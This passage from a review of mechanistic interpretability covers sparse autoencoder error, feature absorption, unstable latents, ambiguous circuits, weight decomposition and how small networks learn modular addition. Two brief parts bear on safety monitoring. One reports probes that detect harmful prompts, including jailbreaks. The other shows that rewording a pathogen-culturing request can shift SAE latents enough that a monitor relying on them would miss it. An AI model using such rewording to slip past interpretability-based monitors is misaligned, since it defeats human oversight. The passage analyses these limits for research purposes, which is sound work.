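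Larger SAEs also fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a large SAE's error on each token fairly well by multiplying a small SAE's error on the same token by a constant. The linear part of the error on individual tokens also shrank as the dictionary grew, while the non-linear part stayed about the same. If the small SAE's failures had come mainly from missing dictionary entries, a dictionary 60 times larger should have fixed many of them.

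To test whether the linear and non-linear parts differ in kind, the team trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the non-linear part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These fairly small differences are consistent with the non-linear part containing fewer undiscovered features, but the new SAE still found plenty of structure there.

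### Small errors with large effects

An error of 20% might be harmless if it were noise that the network ignores. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this in GPT-2 small by replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. He also moved the original activation the same distance in a random direction. In every layer he tested, the reconstruction changed the probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random move did.

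The gap was still there when he replaced the activation of a single token, so it didn't come from many small errors adding up. It was much larger for some tokens than for others, and often large for the same token in several layers. The tokens with the largest gaps had no obvious pattern, and they were not especially rare, for example.

However, random directions may be too easy a comparison. Engels and colleagues report that when later researchers instead moved activations along the difference between two real activations, the gap disappeared, so SAE errors are not uniquely damaging. This is only mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the errors lie in directions the network uses, as we would expect if they contain real information.

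When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which compares the increase in loss from the SAE with the increase from setting the whole activation to zero, a change that severely degrades the model.

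Both figures can be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a loss of 2.0 and zeroing the layer raises it to 12.0. An SAE that scores 98.2% raises the loss to 2.18. That increase of 0.18 is small compared with the increase of 10.0 from zeroing the layer, but loss falls so slowly as developers add computing power that a gap of 0.18 can separate two generations of models. The 10% figure is more informative, although it doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities.

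### More latents and better encoders

Anders and Bloom (2024) had already listed the main possible reasons SAEs leave part of a model's activations unexplained, in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. People might be bad at training SAEs, or might allow too few active latents. The activations might contain a dense signal, or the assumptions behind SAEs might be wrong. Researchers have since tested most of these possibilities at least partly.

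Having too few latents is one cause of the error, since SAEs with more latents have less of it. Training an SAE on a narrower subject also reduces the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose ones in Gemma Scope. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text, and a linear rule could predict less of that error. They had apparently learned medical features that the general SAEs lacked. The non-linear error remained, which suggests that it has another cause.

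Gao and colleagues also found that up to 90% of the latents in large dictionaries could stop firing during training. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and giving inactive latents an extra training signal, but their error floor remained.

The encoder is another plausible source of error, because it has to choose the active latents in a single quick calculation. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of entries. Total FVU fell by only 3–5%, and the non-linear error barely changed, so a weak encoder is not the main problem for those dictionaries. However, the original encoder had helped shape them during training, so a dictionary trained with a better encoder might do better.

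### Features that curve

An SAE has trouble with a feature that isn't a single direction. Suppose a model represents the time of the week as a point on a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold and have found circular ones in real language models.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent one. It can use a few latents that together span the whole plane of the circle, or it can tile the circle with many latents that each cover a short arc. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly, but this usually takes two active latents at once. If only one may be active, the average error depends on how many tiles there are:

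| Evenly spaced latents, one active at a time | Variance of the circle unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

Each extra tile reduces the error a little, so training might keep adding tiles to common circles when it could be learning rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They assumed that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the error on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when the SAE devotes $n$ latents to it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If β is smaller, the number of features found, $D$, grows more slowly:

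$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, and ten times as many latents find only five times as many features. In one simulation, most of the dictionary went to a single common manifold, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. This would connect the two kinds of dark matter, because an SAE that kept improving its reconstruction of circles would not find the features for coffee shops.

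It isn't clear that real SAEs do this. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope latents fire, and measured β at about 0.05 on artificial spheres, which would be the bad case. But every point on those spheres had the same strength. When they let the strength vary, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Real features probably vary in strength. Olah argues in his July 2024 notes that a well-behaved multidimensional feature must, with each point on the curve lying on a ray from the origin.

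Tiling a curved feature should also leave many dictionary entries pointing in almost the same direction, but the team saw little of this in Gemma Scope. In some SAEs, only 10 to 100 latents had a very close neighbour, and in the SAE they checked, those neighbours never fired. InceptionV1 had more close pairs, but they could be duplicates. Curved features exist, but nobody has shown that they cause much of the error in large language models.

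### Dense signals and the wrong target

SAEs are built on the assumption that each activation contains only a few features. If part of the activation is a signal that is always present and spread over many dimensions, a small number of latents cannot reproduce it. Engels and colleagues included such a dense term in their model of the error but did not commit to an explanation for it. It could be noise or non-linear features. Gao and colleagues suggested that noise with no structure would produce an error floor like the one they saw.

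SAEs learn some dense latents, which fire on a large share of all tokens and often look meaningless. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind attributed these to the sparsity penalty, which usually depends only on how many latents fire on average. It penalizes ten latents that each fire on 2% of tokens as much as one that fires on 11% and nine that each fire on 1%. Adding a term for the square of each latent's frequency, which is about three times as large for the second group, removed most of the dense latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

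Removing dense latents may be a mistake if they represent something real. Delisle and Tan cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who concluded that dense latents are meaningful features rather than defects. Some come in pairs that point in opposite directions along the main direction of variation in the activations. In many models, this direction exists because a few tokens have enormous activations, which allow attention heads to attend to those tokens with little effect on the output.

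This is the best-understood dense signal so far, and researchers can now correct for it. Delisle and Tan found that on tokens with enormous activations, standard SAEs for three models used about 63 of their 64 active latents on entries at least partly aligned with this one direction. When they subtracted the direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, the error on everything else fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. The share of the error that this direction accounts for therefore varies widely between models. Engels and colleagues had proposed a similar fix in 2024, which was to give SAEs a small separate channel for dense signals.

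The deeper problem may be using reconstruction as the target, because a perfect reconstruction isn't necessarily a good explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry for each possible direction. Such a dictionary would explain nothing about the network. Total error can also rise when part of the reconstruction improves. Delisle and Tan rescaled the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B to make their variance more even, which lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4% but raised the total error, the number most papers report, to 2.4 times its previous level.

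### How low the error is now

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction in SAEs with 64 active latents was between 12% and 33% of the variance, depending on the model. Their correction would bring the worst case, Qwen-2.5-7B, down to about 22%. These SAEs were small, with at most 33,000 latents and only 5 million training tokens, so larger ones should do somewhat better. The curve from 2024 gives 22% for a million latents. The dominant direction barely affects that figure, because the Gemma Scope SAEs it is based on have nearly the same error with and without that direction.

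Total error also understates how much some other public SAEs miss. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the total error. In Qwen-Scope, a 2026 collection for Qwen models, it is about 99 times the total unless one first removes the few tokens with extreme activations, as Qwen-Scope's developers did in training. The same problem occurs in DINOv2, an image model, where an SAE with a total error of 1.3% left 34% unexplained outside the dominant direction.

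Good SAEs still miss roughly a tenth to a third of the variance that matters. Two years of better architectures have not brought that share close to zero.

### When simpler probes won

Perhaps SAEs don't need to be complete to be useful. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a test of this on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, using the task of detecting whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction. The researchers trained detectors on some types of trick and tested them on others.

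The simple baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation and learns the weights from labelled examples. The SAE versions could use only a few latents. The team expected them to do better on new tricks, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new tricks, scoring above 0.999, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, the SAE detector fitted them well but was clearly worse on new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

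In one comparison, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, so that it could use everything the SAE had kept. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar types of prompt, but by 0.048 on new ones. At the resulting score of about 0.95, the probe would misrank about one pair of prompts in 20, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the original activations. The dark matter, the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction, therefore contained information about harm, and it mattered most in unfamiliar cases.

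The team decided to deprioritize basic research on SAEs, at least for a while, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They said their own result was not enough to justify this. Other groups had found similar problems when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget things. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports that SAE probes did worse on average than ordinary probes across many datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, describes how they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare with.

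Detecting known concepts may be the wrong use for an SAE. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should find, whereas an SAE can find things nobody thought to look for. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, one latent separated harmful from harmless prompts very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find flaws of this kind with simpler methods, so this advantage is uncertain.

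Smith and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers got a more favourable result on a related task, finding that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Anthropic continued to use extracted features, and in July 2025 Olah's *Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features* reworked the company's early theory of transformers in terms of them. Google itself released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

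Some of the poor results may also come from choosing the wrong latents. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by changing five latents picked from the 50 that seemed most important. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked until they excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction, which raised the success rate to 32%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same correction raised the rate from zero to only 4%, too small a gain to justify going back to SAEs for that model.

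## Which parts a network should be divided into

Picking the right latents is especially hard because there is no fixed set to pick from. Many of the latents change if a researcher trains another sparse autoencoder on the same activations with a bigger dictionary, or even just a different random seed. Single neurons and pieces of the network's weights are also candidates for its basic parts. Several of these divisions give interpretable parts, and researchers don't agree on how to tell which parts are real.

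*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of parts as one that is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its parts breaks down into simpler ones). Many researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find such a set.

### One latent becomes several

There were early signs that a network might not have a single correct division into parts. Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

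The sparsity penalty rewards it. Suppose a layer represents base64 letters as (1, 0.3) and base64 digits as (1, −0.3), so that the first coordinate is what they have in common. With λ = 0.1, three dictionaries do the following on a letter:

| Dictionary | Active latents | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for base64, (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.100 | 0.190 |
| The same entry, plus (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the details | 1.0 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
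| One entry for letters and one for digits | 1.04 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

The second dictionary arguably gives the best explanation, since it has one latent for what letters and digits share and others for how they differ. But training favours the third, which has no latent for "base64".

The penalty can also favour latents that combine unrelated features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, so that two are active for a blue square. A larger one with nine latents can have one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" each have strength 1 and are at right angles, the activations for a blue square add up to 2 in the small SAE and 1.41 in the large one. A "blue square" latent therefore lowers the large SAE's loss even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

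Splitting is often harmless. One Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for words starting with "L" and words starting with "l", and anyone who wants both can easily add them together.

### A general latent with holes in it

A related problem is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in Gemma Scope that seemed to detect words starting with "S". It activated on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word activated instead. They named this problem feature absorption.

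The arithmetic is much like that of the blue square. Suppose "snake" activates a "starts with S" feature with strength 1, and "short" activates both this feature and one for the word itself, each with strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each feature has to activate both latents on "short", for a total of 2. If the "short" latent's entry instead points halfway between the two features, that latent can reconstruct the activation exactly by itself, with a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 29%. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off on "short", even though the word starts with S, because otherwise the reconstruction would contain too much of that feature.

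Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

They also checked that the "short" latent in Gemma was doing the other latent's job. Ablating it badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent.

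They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger or sparser SAEs. The Arabic latent that missed some instances of "al-" in 2023 may have been an early case. Such gaps hardly matter for spelling, but a latent for deception could also miss some instances, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal this.

### The same data, a different random start

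If SAEs find the network's true parts, two training runs on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

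The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs latents from one SAE with latents from another to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

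Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had explanations that predicted their activity well, so they weren't all noise. The overlap between SAEs was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than the newer kind that keeps the *k* largest latents.

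When a latent in one SAE has no close match in another, the second SAE may have failed to capture something, or it may represent the same thing along different axes. Suppose two SAEs each cover the same plane with two perpendicular latents, and one pair is rotated by 45° relative to the other. No latent in one pair then has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a latent in the other, even though both pairs cover the plane.

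Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that different training runs can divide much the same space along different axes. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared in other runs. The average was about 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, though the 2026 study used smaller SAEs and compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared in almost every run or in almost none. Together, the latents that rarely reappeared still covered much the same region of activation space in each run.

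The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. Many unstable latents tracked punctuation or fragments of words.

So the instability is less alarming than it seems from the 30% figure, at least in GPT-2. But agreement between runs doesn't show that a latent is real. Training favors absorbing "starts with S" into "short" in every run, so the same error could appear in all of them.

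### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues tested the other two requirements, completeness and atomicity. To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and an SAE with 768 had nothing like it. Latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

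To test whether latents are atomic, researchers trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. It had to reconstruct each direction from an average of four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with "E". Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

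The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which is good evidence that large SAEs partly recombine what small ones find. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these breakdowns miss nearly half of what distinguishes the large SAE's latents. Even a perfect breakdown wouldn't show that the network processes Einstein as a combination, because later layers might respond to the whole direction and never use the parts separately. The meta-SAE is also subject to the same sparsity pressure as other SAEs, so the parts it finds may not be atomic.

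### Better scores for worse parts

Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that this comparison can favour the wrong dictionary.

Researchers built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, with some pairs occurring together more or less often than chance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that could use 11 active latents at a time recovered every feature exactly. An SAE limited to five mixed features together in all its latents, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE given the correct dictionary and the same limit.

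The wrong dictionary has lower error because one mixed latent can stand in for several features that often occur together. Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, with a negative sign. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "not Harry Potter". The paper also proves, for its setting, that when the limit is too low the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training that started from it would move away.

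Allowing too many active latents also mixes features, but many latents stay correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number at which the dictionary entries overlap least, which was the correct number in the toy model. In Gemma 2 2B, small sets of latents also detected known concepts best at that number. By this measure, most SAEs in common use have too few active latents. This method is useful in practice, but it assumes that the network has a definite set of features. It also would not necessarily prevent absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found across a wide range of sparsity levels.

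### Circuits that fit equally well

The choice of circuit can be just as ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a tiny example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B both copy it, and the output is "A or B". A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Choosing the smaller circuit doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because both are the same size.

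More experiments do help in this case. If a researcher sets A to 0 while X is 1, the real output stays at 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. Real networks, however, have far too many parts for anyone to try every combination. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the possible explanations of very small networks and found multiple circuits with zero error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

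Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the usual faithfulness score can at least be used to identify the better of two equal-sized circuits. They used ten partly artificial models with known mechanisms and four language-model tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits. The score measured how closely a circuit matched the full model's output probabilities when signals from outside the circuit were replaced. The better circuit was the one that more often gave the right answer on new prompts, which in nearly all tasks meant the full model's answer.

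When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons between altered circuits in the ten known models. Among circuits that automated methods found for the language-model tasks, it did so in 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons, depending on the method. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so the score is informative. Its mistakes were also mostly small, lowering accuracy by one or two percentage points on average. But when the researchers replaced the outside signals with zeros, the score was wrong about 70% of the time in two of the ten known models, and it sometimes ranked a much worse circuit above the known mechanism.

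The likely cause is that replacing signals outside the circuit also changes the circuit's inputs. Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent mistakes and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96. They tried up to 50 combinations for each pair, so some corrections may be due to chance, although every correction had to work on new prompts. They counted only mistakes that affect the answers, so they would miss a case like A and B, where the wrong circuit answers perfectly.

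### What the 2026 proofs cover

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, took a more formal approach. They did not prove that a network has no unique set of parts. They proved limits on how far an SAE or transcoder can depart from the layer it is supposed to represent. For an SAE, the guarantee has the form

$$\|h - \text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

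where $\mathcal{H}$ is a region of activation space around a sentence and the left-hand side is the largest error in any coordinate. A small δ means that the SAE stays close to the network everywhere in the region, including at points nobody has tested.

The guarantee depends on the region, which is built by replacing words with synonyms, running the results through the model, and enclosing the activations at each layer. The proof covers everything inside that region, but not every possible paraphrase. It treats each layer separately because current tools can't handle a whole language model. The main results are for GPT-2.

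The guaranteed bounds were loose, especially in later layers. The largest errors the researchers could find also grew in later layers, so the proof method wasn't the only cause. Retraining an SAE with the bound in mind reduced δ by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest latents were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when the sentence was paraphrased.

In one example, a sentence about culturing a pathogen activates SAE latents for pathogens. After a small change of wording, the strongest latents are about workplace culture, so a safety monitor that relied on them would let the request through. This is a serious problem for monitoring, but the SAE may not be the cause. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that altered a single word, so its internal features may have changed too.

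### Choosing parts by their purpose

One response is to stop looking for a single correct division. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that biologists describe mechanisms at several levels without treating any one level as the only correct one. On this view, a decomposition is good if it helps people predict and change what the network does, and different tasks may need different decompositions. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

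This is sensible when the task provides a score, as steering does. It is less helpful for showing that a model has no representation of some dangerous idea. If a third of one SAE's latents are missing from eight others, failing to find a latent for the idea in a single SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Dividing up the weights

Another response is to decompose the weights, which do the computing, instead of the activations. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended an existing weight-decomposition method to transformers and found pieces of GPT-2's weights for concepts such as golf and basketball. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed all the attention and MLP weights of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

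They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece measures how far its input points along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any given input. Removing the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. To enforce this, the method searches during training for the combinations that change the output most.

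This last requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the method replaced one piece with three near-copies at full strength, each needed in a different context. On any input, two would count as unneeded, so leaving them in should be harmless, but keeping all three would make the output three times too large.

Decomposing a network this way seems to work. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used more entries whenever they had more. The main decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and processing a token required 205 of them on average. Many of the pieces were readable, including some attention pieces that spanned several attention heads.

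The pieces are far from a complete account. With only the needed ones kept, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about where it had been 12% of the way through training. A longer search for damaging combinations broke the decomposition completely, so some supposedly unneeded pieces matter together. A few pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, much like polysemantic neurons. A steady number of pieces is encouraging, but it doesn't prove they are the right ones. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since applied weight decomposition to larger models, including Qwen-3-8b.

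### Networks with clear parts from the start

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build networks that would be easier to divide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

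They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

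A circuit for closing brackets predicted new errors more specifically than most interpretability results do. The model has to end a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the signal, and a stray bracket in an earlier comment should inflate it. Gao and colleagues tried both, and the full model made the predicted mistakes.

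Sparse models, in which most weights are zero, have clearer parts but need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same ability. The team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a model of fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some neurons in the more complicated circuits still serve several functions.

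The team therefore also tried using sparse models to explain ordinary, dense ones. They trained a sparse model along with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. In two early tests, they changed a readable part of the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, whose output moved in the expected direction. But each bridge is itself a kind of SAE, with the sparse model's activations as its latents, so researchers would still have to show that the dense model uses the same parts.

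## A puzzle explained within about a year: how small networks learn modular addition

Researchers can give an ordinary network a simpler task instead of building a simpler network. This approach led to one of the quickest explanations in interpretability. The case matters because judging the field's speed only by puzzles that stayed open for years would make all progress look slow.

The task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 + 6 = 2, because counting starts again at 0 after 6.

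### Memorizing first

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of modular sums, or of another operation, and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 3 comes before 4.

Their most dramatic example was division modulo 97. The network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other examples barely improved for the next 100,000. That accuracy then climbed to nearly 100% by about a million steps. The team called this delayed generalization "grokking". Weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, made generalization much easier. The team also found a clue to the mechanism when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition and saw that the numbers lay around a circle.

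### Adding by rotation

A year later, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explained what the circle was for. The main network was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

By their account, the network turns each number $a$ into an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. Here $p$ is the modulus and $k$, the frequency, is a whole number that sets how far around the circle each step goes. The network stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, and adds two angles with the identities from school trigonometry:

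$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks at the right answer.

For 3 + 6 modulo 7, with $k = 1$, each step is 51.4°. The number 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 becomes (0.62, −0.78), with the cosine first. The cosine of the sum is (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the sine is (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97. This is exactly where the number 2 sits on the circle. The scores are as follows:

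| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores highest with either frequency alone, but using both increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

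### Testing the account

If this is how the network adds, it should need those five frequencies and little else. Nanda and colleagues removed each one from the network's outputs in turn, and the loss rose considerably every time. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. When they blocked the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the neurons affect the answer, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

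The account also made the sudden improvement less mysterious. The team went back through training and measured the loss with only the five key frequencies left in the outputs, and the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed.

| Passes through the data | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without them | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorization | High | Falls | High |
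| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network was therefore building the general algorithm for thousands of passes before its test loss dropped. The drop came when weight decay removed the memorized answers, which needed larger weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, these networks didn't grok at all. But researchers can compute the two measures only once they know which frequencies the finished network uses, and the team had no way to predict when the drop would come.

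In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the same delay in generalization with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. So why a network generalizes late is a broader question than how it adds.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Five months after Nanda and colleagues' paper, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that similar networks can add in another way. It called the rotation algorithm the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The Clock has to multiply, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

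The Pizza has a weakness that makes it easy to detect. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, which have a different sum. In general, the Pizza's score is

$$\left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

and the extra factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. Modulo 7 with $k = 1$, the correct answer to 1 + 1 scores 1.00, but the correct answer to 3 + 6 scores only 0.22.

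Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer whose attention was fixed to treat all positions equally. When they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's outputs, and the Clock formula explained 75%. With one circle, the network got only 33% of sums right and failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91%, because each circle works for some of the differences on which the others fail.

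Other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles. Even a well-tested explanation of one trained network evidently did not explain how networks in general do the task.

### Two accounts of the same network

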